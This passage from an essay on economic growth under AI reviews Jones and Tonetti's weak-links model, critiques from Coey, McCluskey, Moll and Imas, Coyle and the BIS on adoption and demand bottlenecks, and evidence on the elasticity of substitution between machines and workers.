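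This strongly supports weak links if the numbers are right, but one input has an unusual source. Nobody publishes statistics on the fraction of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti got it from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They first asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in an industry, including only tasks that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did at roughly ten-year intervals, and told it to use only reputable empirical sources. The average rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

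Those numbers fit a constant fraction much better than a constant number of tasks. The yearly increase fell from 0.9 percentage points before 1975 to 0.4 after 2000, while the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines took over stayed between 1.6% and 1.9% a year. A constant fraction produces steady growth in the 2019 model. But a language model might also produce this pattern by smoothly filling in the gaps between scattered descriptions of the century in its training data. Jones and Tonetti have not yet reported a check against human coders or repeated runs, and in their January draft they described the use of ChatGPT as the key "weak link" in their results.

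Their robustness tests for private business show how much depends on it.

| | Main estimate (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | Automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most | −0.1% | 0.4% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people, at least | 3.6 points | 2.2 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950, at least | 87% | 57% | 134% | not given |

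Changing σ alters the size of the effect, and with σ at 0.5, TFP would have fallen without further automation. Halving the estimated automation rate weakens the result far more, because almost all TFP growth could then have come from people and other sources. Jones and Tonetti leave the last cell blank, but a 0.1-point lead for machines over people can account for only about 3% of TFP growth. Since 0.1 is a lower bound, machines could still have improved much faster than people, but the data would no longer show it. The claim that automation drove most growth since 1950 therefore depends heavily on whether ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is about right.

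### Two simulated futures

In the second half of the paper, automation leads to more automation. People spend part of output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas that improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Output then rises and funds more research, a loop that Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

In the first of two simulations, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in private business since 1950, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth accelerates, but only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above what steady 2% growth would give. In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes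 infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The model's equations produce infinite income when growth keeps accelerating, but something outside the model, such as energy or land, would limit growth first.

Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last tasks at each speed of automation: machines eventually do everything, people permanently keep 3% of tasks, or the human fraction shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at a given task. They chose that rate by introspection. If automation continues at its historical pace, the slower speed, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so whether machines can ever do the very last tasks hardly matters for growth this century.

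Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which the paper measures with a number called Φ. Above one, each round of ideas leads to a larger round and growth has no upper limit. Below one, growth settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth, here 1% a year. Φ is about 2.06 at the computer industry's speed and 0.95 at the speed of private business. The second figure implies that growth will eventually settle at 19% a year, which is odd for a scenario that Jones and Tonetti describe as a continuation of historical patterns. The economy approaches that rate so slowly that it makes little difference to anyone alive today.

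I would not put much weight on the 19%.

Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ roughly by adding human improvement to x/(1 − σ) and dividing by the economy's initial growth rate, so any error in ChatGPT's automation rate directly affects Φ. If the true rate is a quarter higher, Φ is about 1.18 and growth eventually explodes. If the true rate is half as high, Φ is about 0.57 and growth ends up at 1.3%. The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive to this error. Even with Φ at 1.18, the explosion is nearly three centuries away, according to a rough formula in the paper's appendix.

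The revisions support the same conclusion. The January draft had income in 2060 at 19% above trend, the March version has 13%, and slides that Jones presented on 1 May 2026 have 15%. The fast scenario has changed more, and its growth rate for 2040 rose from just under 10% in the March version to 13% in the May slides. In the March version, that scenario also starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the normal US rate. Its dates make more sense as years after a break with the past than as calendar predictions.

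SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named Federal Reserve task force* reports that Jones went on leave from Stanford in 2026 to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic. The new job is unlikely to explain his forecast of slow growth, because an AI company generally has more to gain from forecasts of fast growth, and the January and March drafts list him only at Stanford and the National Bureau of Economic Research.

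### Objections to the model's structure

In response to the January draft, Coey argued that nothing about the model is particularly "AI", since a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Several of Coey's objections are about how the model treats innovation and workers.

One objection builds on Coey's earlier point that expensive bottlenecks attract inventors. In the simulations, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same percentage, so inventors can't concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back. But bottlenecks have attracted inventors since 1950, and the measured automation rate already includes what they achieved. The objection justifies a higher forecast only if AI makes research easier to redirect than it was. That seems plausible for a general system that can learn many jobs, but Coey doesn't estimate how large the effect would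 be.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) goes further towards a rival model, in which machines improve at a task by accumulating data from it. When tasks are complements, machines' productivity at the next task to be automated keeps pace with their productivity at the tasks they already do, so automation advances steadily until, in the limit, machines do everything. Complementarity then helps to remove the weak links. The proof doesn't establish when this would happen, and it assumes that machines can learn any task from enough data, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

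Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a third input that people can build by investing in AI and that can do a task in place of a person or an ordinary machine. Jones and Tonetti's definition of capital already includes any input that people can accumulate and that fully replaces a worker, so treating digital workers separately changes the forecast only if they spread to new tasks faster than older machines did. They would matter a great deal if they could do every task. If they can do only cognitive work, the earlier calculation still applies, and the one-time gain at σ = 0.3 is between 19% and 48%.

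A third objection is that AI may change numbers that the model treats as fixed, including how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti use the earlier estimate that 1% more research effort eventually yields a third of 1% more ideas. If AI raised that to half of 1%, Φ in the slow scenario would go from 0.95 to about 1.43 and growth would eventually explode. But by the same formula, the explosion would still be more than a century away if growth started at 2%. The formula is crude, and at the computer industry's speed it gives 23 years where the full simulation takes nearly 40. Still, better research doesn't seem to be enough for explosive growth soon unless it also speeds up automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which, similarly, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

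Coey's last point may be the hardest to reconcile with the model. In the model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so a computer never makes a person better at the person's own task. Yet many people use AI alongside their own work. If AI helped an electrician rewire a building in half the time, the weak link would have improved. Jones and Tonetti could reply that rewiring is several tasks, and that the machine has taken over the diagnosis while the electrician still pulls the cable. That reply works only if the job divides neatly into tasks. Otherwise, the assumed 0.5% a year for human improvement is too low. If people keep some tasks permanently, the model's long-run growth rate equals that figure, so it is too low as well.

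Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and that "it takes a model to beat a model".

### General-purpose robots and the pace of automation

The investor Peter McCluskey mostly accepts the model but expects faster growth. In Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. McCluskey attributes the difference to robots, predicting that they will do general physical labour as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever tasks growth requires. If so, σ between human and machine tasks would stop mattering, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour.

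McCluskey suggests that these assumptions would produce explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. As a rough check, if capital's share of income is stable, growth per person in the model is the baseline plus x/(1 − σ), where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires x to be nearly a fifth. The rate since 1950 has been 1.7%, and in computers and software, the fastest industries Jones and Tonetti measured, it has been 3 to 4%. McCluskey forecasts that the share of tasks done by humans will fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030, which would mean automating about a third of the remaining tasks every year.

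So the model allows 30% growth, but only with automation at more than ten times its historical pace. In the same equation, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the contribution of a given automation rate by only 60%. That effect seems too small to support McCluskey's claim that the low value of σ explains almost all of the slowness in the forecasts.

The evidence for such a jump is much better for cognitive work than for physical work. McCluskey cites a graph from the evaluator METR showing that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and other benchmarks on which AI is rapidly matching or beating people at cognitive tasks. These benchmarks don't test McCluskey's claim that the pattern will carry over to physical tasks. McCluskey also notes that the data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what general-purpose AI can do. That is a fair criticism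 of using the past as a guide, but it doesn't show that the new pace will be ten times the old one.

McCluskey argues that software is no longer the main obstacle for robots, citing two research systems that learned dexterous manipulation. In McCluskey's view, robots still need fairly ordinary hardware engineering, plus the computing power and data to train them for particular jobs. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. McCluskey could answer that those cars were built for one job, while a general-purpose robot could move from one job to the next. But the car already existed, and only the driver had to be automated. Most of the physical work in Jones and Tonetti's examples, such as rewiring an old house or looking after a confused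 patient at night, needs a new machine as well.

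## The case that adoption and demand set the pace

A robot that could rewire an old house would add nothing to output until builders bought it, changed how they work and found customers. Some economists and technologists expect these steps to set the pace of growth even if machines can soon do most jobs. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in rich countries over the next 10 to 15 years. They have bet money on a version of that claim. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though they don't offer it as a forecast.

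They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. For incomes to double by then, growth would have to average 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Growth is unlikely to jump overnight. If it starts at 2% and rises steadily, it has to reach about 7.5% in the fifteenth year for incomes to double. This exercise can't rule out a tenfold rise, but it shows how large an increase in incomes a forecast of double-digit growth implies.

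### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. But they argue that this result depends on five assumptions, which probably won't all hold in practice.

The first is that automation is fast and covers the whole economy. Latham-Proença estimates that growth reaches double digits only once machines have taken over between half and three quarters of the tasks people now do. At the pace Jones and Tonetti measured for the period since 1950, machines would take over only about 23% of the remaining human tasks in 15 years.

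The second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. According to Moll and Imas, spending could shift toward messy jobs that resist automation, scarce physical inputs, and "relational goods", for which buyers value the human relationship itself. The effect on growth depends on spending shares. If automated goods and services receive half of all spending and their output grows 18% a year while everything else grows 2%, the whole economy grows 10%. If their share falls to a fifth, their output has to grow 42% a year to keep total growth at 10%.

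Third, someone has to buy the output, and firms have to expect enough sales to invest in producing it. Fourth, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the economic value that AI creates. An attack that reduced a year's output by 5% would cut that year's growth from 12% to 6.4%. Output would later recover from temporary damage, so attacks would have to be frequent or do lasting damage to rule out a decade of fast growth.

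The fifth assumption is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. It seems less necessary than the others, since the fully automated economy in Latham-Proença's model grows 18% a year without any new inventions. But if machinery produced much less for its cost, the economy would need better technology or much more investment to reach double-digit growth.

If each assumption had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. At 70% each, the chance would be 17%. But the assumptions aren't independent. An AI system that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu made the same point in defence of explosive growth, arguing that the objections to it were correlated.

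Moll and Imas suspect that people who forecast double-digit growth are extrapolating from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. AI companies are unusual places to work, so this might explain a mistaken forecast, but critics still have to show that the forecast's assumptions are wrong.

### How long firms take to reorganise

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and with people who treat today's professions and institutions as fixed. They argue that slow clinical trials are a real bottleneck for new medicines, but that people who point this out should then ask how to make the trials faster.

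Their position developed from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The word "normal" has caused some confusion, since the essay also applies it to electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they mean AI is a tool that spreads through society as earlier tools did, which can take decades after the invention. They don't mean that AI is mundane or predictable.

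Electric motors are the usual example of slow adoption. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899. They took about two more decades to reach half. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand near the shafts. Owners gained little by replacing the engine with one large motor. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building.

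This kind of reorganisation also distorts the statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and yearly sales of $10 million. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers to redesign procedures, clean up records and train colleagues to use AI. Yearly sales fall to $9 million while total hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. In the third year the ten return to serving customers and sales reach $12 million. Measured productivity jumps by a third, although the firm is only 20% more productive than at the start.

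Measured productivity dips at first because statisticians count the hours the ten employees spent building a better-organised firm but omit most of that investment from output. Later they count the extra sales but not the investment that produced them, so they overstate the improvement. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and later climb the productivity J-curve.

So weak productivity figures in a technology's early years are poor evidence that it will never raise productivity. But the output missed because of the J-curve can't exceed what firms spend on uncounted reorganisation. If that spending rose from nothing to 5% of GDP over five years, official growth would be about one percentage point a year too low. The statistics would still show extraordinary growth in an economy growing 20% a year. Part of the delay is also real, since the ten employees spend two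 years making nothing that a customer can buy.

Supporters of explosive growth reply that competition will force firms to adopt AI, and that new firms built around AI will have nothing to reorganise. If AI-run firms started with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have more than half of it within six years. This makes the slow conversion of existing factories a less certain guide to how fast AI will spread. However, US online retailers had no shops to convert either, and their share of retail sales took about 25 years to grow from 1% to 16%, according to the Census Bureau. They had to build warehouses and delivery networks, and shoppers had to change their habits.

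The reply is strongest for digital services whose quality buyers can easily check, such as translation or routine programming. A new firm can sell these worldwide within days, and customers lose little by switching. The reply is weaker in schools, hospitals and public offices, where a better competitor often can't take over the incumbent's work, and in trades that require a licence. A new manufacturer avoids retraining existing staff but still needs a building, machinery and a power connection.

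AI-run firms would also need AI that can choose a product, negotiate with a supplier and decide when to abandon a plan. These look more like open-ended tasks than tasks with easily checked answers, and Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on the two. If AI becomes good at open-ended work too, much of the argument from slow reorganisation will apply only to existing firms, and the important question will be how quickly new firms can replace them.

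### What people would spend the money on

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle asks what the extra productivity will be for. She observes that most economic studies of AI concern how much more people could produce, and that few address which needs the new output would meet.

Coyle's examples show how a technology can transform an economy and later make up only a small share of it. A fifteenth-century scribe took about two years to finish an illuminated manuscript. Within fifty years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were making millions of books a year. Printing is now about 0.5% of UK GDP, and electricity generation about 2%. A 50% rise in electricity output would directly add only about 1% to GDP, though cheap power might also help other industries.

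Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, as people spend a smaller share of their money on the work it makes cheap. This is the Baumol effect again, and its strength depends on how much stays expensive. When printing became cheap, people could spend the savings on food, housing and travel, whose prices had not fallen as fast. If AI and robots made nearly everything cheap at once, people would have few sectors with slow productivity growth to spend the savings on.

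Demand may also take longer to satisfy than people expect. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas uses lighting as an example of limited demand, because its real price fell about 40,000-fold from 1800 to the 1990s but people didn't use 40,000 times as much. A reader replied that use per person had risen about 13,000-fold. If both figures are roughly right, real spending on light per person fell by only about two thirds, and people found uses for light that nobody in 1800 would have thought of.

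Coyle predicts that value will move towards human relationships and perhaps handmade things, because machine-made output will be almost free. Some people already seem to pay for human service when a machine would do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of baristas, who earned an average of $17.47 an hour in Washington, DC, although machines could already pour coffee. On this account, productivity elsewhere in the economy made customers rich enough to pay people to serve them. But baristas also clean, restock and deal with confused orders, so their wages don't show how much customers would pay for human contact alone.

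Proponents of explosive growth reply that human service need not limit growth. Restrepo classes this kind of work as supplementary, meaning that output can grow indefinitely without more of it. How much this work slows growth still depends on its share of spending. Suppose human-made goods and services receive 30% of spending and don't grow, while the output of everything else grows 30% a year. The economy then grows 21% a year, which is still explosive. If the human-made share rises to 90%, growth falls to 3%.

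A preference for human service could therefore rule out explosive growth only if people spent a rising share of their income on it. That would happen if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human-made and machine-made things were well below one, or if people wanted disproportionately more human service as they got richer. Both conditions are plausible for childcare and live music, but less so for car parts, software or electricity, where buyers rarely know or care who did the work.

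### Who would buy the output

The last worry is that automation could take away the incomes that people need to buy what machines produce. Imas illustrates this with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners of capital, who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten of each a day. When machines take over fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so the machines stand mostly idle.

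The first model in Imas's essay makes output depend on spending rather than on what the economy could produce. People consume a basic amount, κ, plus a fraction m of any income. If all output goes to consumption, then

Y = κ + mY, so Y = κ/(1 − m).

In a simple example, workers spend 90% of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20%. If workers receive 60% of income, the share of each extra dollar spent across the economy, m, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. Output equals κ / (1 − m), where κ is spending that does not depend on income, so a κ of 38 gives an output of 100. If AI then cuts the workers' share to 5% and lower prices raise κ to 40, m falls to 0.235 and output falls to about 52.

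Imas doubts that output would shrink, partly because the labour share would have to fall a long way. But with κ at 40, the formula gives lower output as soon as the workers' share drops below 57%, only three points below its starting level. The US labour share has fallen by more than that since 2000, and the economy kept growing. The model therefore seems to exaggerate the danger, mainly because it leaves out investment. When owners don't consume their income, they usually lend it or buy assets, and firms can use the money to invest.

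Imas next adds investment, which starts at 15% of output. After the collapse in wages, keeping output at 100 requires investment to exceed half of output. Interest rates have to fall far enough to make that many projects worthwhile, but they can't go far below zero, because savers could hold cash instead. If rates reach that floor and firms still don't want to invest enough, output falls (to about 37 in Imas's example). Imas calls investment above half of output unrealistic unless profitable projects become much more plentiful.

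The case for explosive growth predicts that there will be profitable projects to invest in. In the simulation behind Latham-Proença's 18% growth figure, people invest 56% of output because machines that can build more machines earn a good return. Raising investment from 25% to 56% of output would cut consumption by about 41% at first, but at 18% growth, consumption would pass its old level in a little over three years. The consumer market can therefore soon become much larger even though its share of output has fallen.

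*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), examines whether firms would keep investing long enough. Automation raises the share of output that goes to investment. This shrinks the consumer market, which could deprive AI innovators of returns. In the model, as described in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, AI can take over a growing share of tasks, workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do, and a firm automates the next task only if it expects the profits to cover the cost.

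A simple example shows how that last decision can go wrong. Suppose automating a task costs $100 million and the product then earns a profit of 10% on its sales. Ignoring interest, the firm's choice looks like this:

| Situation | Yearly sales | Years of profit | Total profit | Does the firm automate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 million | 6 | $120 million | Yes |
| Consumers spend 25% less | $150 million | 6 | $90 million | No |
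| Consumers spend 25% less, but half of the original sales were to other firms | $175 million | 6 | $105 million | Yes |
| Sales hold up, but rivals catch up sooner | $200 million | 4 | $80 million | No |

These rows correspond to the conditions that determine the outcome in the BIS model: how much innovation depends on consumer demand, how quickly competition erodes profits, and how fast AI products and equipment become obsolete. Different settings produce four outcomes. Growth can stay at 2%, rise permanently by a fixed amount, or keep accelerating while the labour share falls towards zero. In the fourth outcome, the demand bottleneck, growth rises temporarily, then drops below its historical rate because firms stop automating.

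The BIS treats these as scenarios and doesn't say which is most likely, since nobody yet knows the values that determine which one will occur. Interest rates could help distinguish them. In the accelerating scenario, profitable investment raises the natural rate of interest, the rate consistent with steady inflation and full use of the economy's capacity. In the demand bottleneck, the natural rate rises at first and then falls below its level before AI, so an early rise would fit either scenario.

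Competition could make the shortage of demand worse. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes firms that each keep the full saving from replacing a worker but bear only part of the lost spending. Suppose one of ten equal firms saves $20,000 by replacing a worker, and the worker's lost income reduces sales across all ten firms by $50,000. The firm loses only $5,000 of those sales, so it goes ahead. The other nine lose $45,000 between them, and a tax of that amount would make the firm take their losses into account.

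Better AI widens this gap. A firm whose machines produce more per task can take customers from its rivals, but when every firm has such machines, prices fall and total revenue still depends on what workers earn. The result supports the claim that competition forces adoption but casts doubt on the idea that adoption will pay for itself. It is compatible with the BIS model, in which firms stop automating, because the two concern different decisions. A firm may have to install existing automation to keep up with its rivals, yet see no profit in paying to develop the next kind.

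Whether investment can replace consumption also depends on who saves. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the problem is too little saving. Young people save for retirement from their wages, and durable software gradually replaces the people who write it. Wages fall, so the young save less and the economy has less to invest. In one simulation, national income first rises 7.8% and then settles 4.2% below its starting point, with 65% less physical capital. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. This model can't describe the same country in the same period as the model in which people save too much.

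Investment can therefore replace consumption if machines earn a good return, people save enough to pay for them, and investors expect somebody to use the output eventually. The user could be a wealthy owner with new wants, a government, or a public that owns some of the machines. Imas favours a sovereign wealth fund that pays dividends to every citizen, with shares that people can't sell. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay treats shortfalls in demand as temporary problems that central banks and governments can correct. That view is more convincing if governments are willing to transfer income, because interest rate cuts won't help much once rates reach their floor.

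A strong preference for human service would also weaken the demand bottleneck. If the island's owners wanted waiters, musicians and teachers as well as fish and coconuts, the other 100 people would earn wages and could buy the rest of the catch. An economy is therefore unlikely to have both problems in severe form, although either could keep growth below double digits.

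## How easily can plentiful inputs replace scarce ones?

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth disagree about how easily a plentiful input can replace a scarce one, which σ measures. Whether buyers will accept a machine-made good in place of a human-made one is part of that question. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, making a third of GDP infinitely productive would raise output by only 14% if σ is 0.25, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. Published estimates of σ for various pairs of inputs run from close to zero to almost 13, but none directly measures it for the tasks AI might take over.

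### Machines and workers

Most of the evidence concerns capital and labour. Economists look for cases where wages rose relative to the cost of machinery, then measure how much firms changed their mix of workers and machinery.

Jones and Tonetti cite three studies of this kind to support their value of 0.3. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues combined the results of many earlier papers, Young used data on US industries, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval used data on US manufacturing plants. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, adds estimates for nine industries in the United States and eleven European countries. The paper is about AI, but its elasticities come from spending on ordinary computers and software between 1998 and 2019.

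| Inputs compared | Source | Estimated σ | Output if a third of GDP became infinitely productive at this σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour | Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Capital and labour | Young | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| Capital and labour | Oberfield and Raval | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.5 to 2.6 times |
| Capital and labour | Bontadini and colleagues | 0.54 | 1.6 times |
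| Software and all other inputs | Bontadini and colleagues | 0.39 | 1.3 times |
| Computers, communications equipment and software, and all other inputs | Bontadini and colleagues | 0.82 | 6.3 times |

The first figure depends heavily on statistical corrections. Gechert and colleagues collected estimates that average 0.9 before correction, and they attribute the gap between that average and the corrected figure to publication bias and problems with some of the methods. At 0.9, the gain in the last column would be 38-fold.

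Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower than σ between capital and labour. When machines get cheaper, a warehouse might add conveyor belts where it already has some, and it might also buy machines to do the packing that people used to do. Estimates of σ between capital and labour include both responses. In the task model, σ covers only the first, because the second is automation. So they treat those estimates as upper bounds on σ between tasks, and consider 0.3 a reasonable choice because it is below most of them.

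This argument assumes that a machine can fully replace a worker within a task. Bontadini and colleagues point out that there are two elasticities, one within tasks and one between them, and that data on total capital and labour can't separate them. For example, a firm might need one driver for every van, whether it delivers parcels to homes or to shops for collection. Cheaper vans wouldn't change the number of vans per driver, so a study of the firm would put σ near zero, even if customers thought the two services almost interchangeable. The estimate for capital and labour would then be far below σ between tasks, so it couldn't be an upper bound.

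Measurement problems could also make the estimates too low. When a firm rents software or computing power through the cloud, national accounts usually record a running expense rather than the use of capital, so they miss part of the firm's move towards machines. Firms also need time to reorganise around new equipment, so a study that covers only a few years will capture only part of their response.

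### What firms spent on computers

Computers' share of US private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti take the fall as a sign that σ is below one.

The fall seems too small for a σ of 0.3, though. Suppose that computing became ten times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000, and that firms used it only for tasks computers already did. At a σ of 0.3, the share would have dropped from 4.3% to 0.9%. It actually dropped to 3.0%, which implies a σ of about 0.84, or about 0.92 if computing became 100 times cheaper.

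Computers took over a great deal of bookkeeping, ticket sales and navigation in those years, and these new tasks could explain the difference. But the share alone can't distinguish a σ of 0.3 with many new tasks from a σ near 0.9 with few, and the estimate of 0.82 from Bontadini and colleagues is compatible with both.

Bontadini and colleagues also simulate a 10% annual fall in the price of computers, communications equipment and software. These inputs' share of costs falls to zero within 30 years, and labour's share rises. The direction follows from the low elasticities, but the timing is unreliable because their equation subtracts roughly the same number of percentage points from the share every year, so the share must eventually reach zero. With a constant σ of 0.82, it would shrink more and more slowly without ever reaching zero.

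### What firms spend on AI

The price of AI is falling much faster than the price of computers did. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the cost of computing power. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

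Other measures show slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score falls five- to tenfold a year. Bontadini and colleagues find a fall of 38.5% a year after adjusting for capability, mainly because they track the launch prices of leading models rather than the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Prices have fallen far more for someone who wants last year's performance than for someone who always buys the best model.

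AI's share of spending has grown quickly as AI has become cheaper. If σ were below one and AI did only a fixed set of tasks, that share should have shrunk. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts US investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running a benchmark on the newest models has stayed flat or risen, although the cost of achieving any given score has fallen sharply.

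Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, so each unit of computing power became about a third cheaper every year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Together, these figures imply that spending on chips is growing by almost 70% a year. If buyers were responding only to the lower price, σ would be roughly 2.3.

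Companies are clearly responding to more than the price. AI can now do work that it couldn't do at any price in 2023, and companies are also buying chips for customers they expect to have later. Computers' share of income rose for several years before it fell, so rising spending on AI is compatible with either a low or a high σ. Bontadini and colleagues add that the recent rise in the income share of software and other digital capital occurred mostly within the software industry, with only a modest increase elsewhere.

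A better test would track spending on something AI has done well for years, such as routine translation. If the price of translation of a fixed quality fell by 90% and people bought only five times as much, spending would halve, which would suggest a σ below one for that task. Total spending on AI can't show this because it mixes old tasks with new ones.

### What the pandemic showed about remote work

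The highest estimate comes from Matthew Barnett's 2025 essay for Epoch AI. Barnett asks what would happen if AI could do every task that a person can do from home with a computer. An AI model classified 34% of the tasks in a US government database of occupations as tasks of this kind.

Barnett uses the pandemic to estimate σ between remote and in-person work. About a third of US workers moved to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from people who stopped working. If remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work, GDP should have fallen much more. Barnett fitted the production formula to US data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9, but says to take the exact value with a "huge grain of salt".

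Barnett therefore considers a range of values for σ. The pessimistic case uses 0.5, borrowed from studies of how readily people give up food for other goods. In this case, GDP would roughly double if AI supplied 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work and half of the displaced workers moved to in-person jobs. The optimistic case uses a σ of 10. Barnett says GDP would then grow more than tenfold, though the formula gives about 30-fold to 300-fold.

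Barnett considers the optimistic case more likely, partly because of research on how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other. In a meta-analysis of 682 estimates of σ between these two groups, drawn from 72 studies, most estimates were between 1 and 3. Correcting for publication bias suggested that the true value might be closer to 4.

Neither kind of evidence fits the question very well. The pandemic showed how well people could do the same task from home, such as teaching by video call in 2020, whereas the growth forecast depends on whether extra bookkeeping can make up for a shortage of nurses. The jobs that moved were also the easiest to move, and large government payments supported spending while they did.

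Skilled and unskilled workers can often do each other's tasks. A graduate can work as a clerk, and an experienced clerk can do some of a graduate's work, so a high elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two groups partly reflects people switching tasks. Estimates of σ between occupations are closer to the σ between tasks used in the task model. Anders Humlum studied Danish firms that adopted robots and estimated σ between occupations at about 0.5.

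Barnett acknowledges that the pandemic data might instead mean that far more than a third of work could have been done remotely all along. Barnett argues that this wouldn't change the conclusion, because AI could then take over more of the economy. But it would change the numbers a great deal. With σ at 0.5 and no one changing jobs, raising the remote share from 34% to 50% increases the maximum gain from 1.5-fold to twofold. A tenfold gain would require a remote share of 90%.

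It isn't clear that 0.5 is a safe lower bound either. Enghin Atalay's estimates of how easily US industries can replace one purchased input with another are close to zero. For example, a car maker that runs out of tyres can't use extra windscreens instead.

The formula also assumes that σ stays the same however much remote work there is. Even if the estimate of 10 were right for 2020, σ could fall sharply as the amount of remote work changed.

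Suppose a clinic can treat a patient mainly by video, which takes three hours of remote work and one hour of in-person work, or mainly on site, which takes one hour of remote work and three hours of in-person work. Patients don't mind which they get. With 100 hours of each, the clinic can treat 50 patients, 25 each way.

| Remote hours | In-person hours | Patients treated mainly by video | Patients treated mainly on site | Total |
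|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Up to 300 remote hours, every four extra hours allow the clinic to treat one more patient. Beyond that, extra remote hours add no patients, because the clinic has already moved everyone to video and each patient still needs an hour in person. An economist who saw only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that remote and in-person work were perfect substitutes, and predict about 25,000 patients from 100,000 remote hours.

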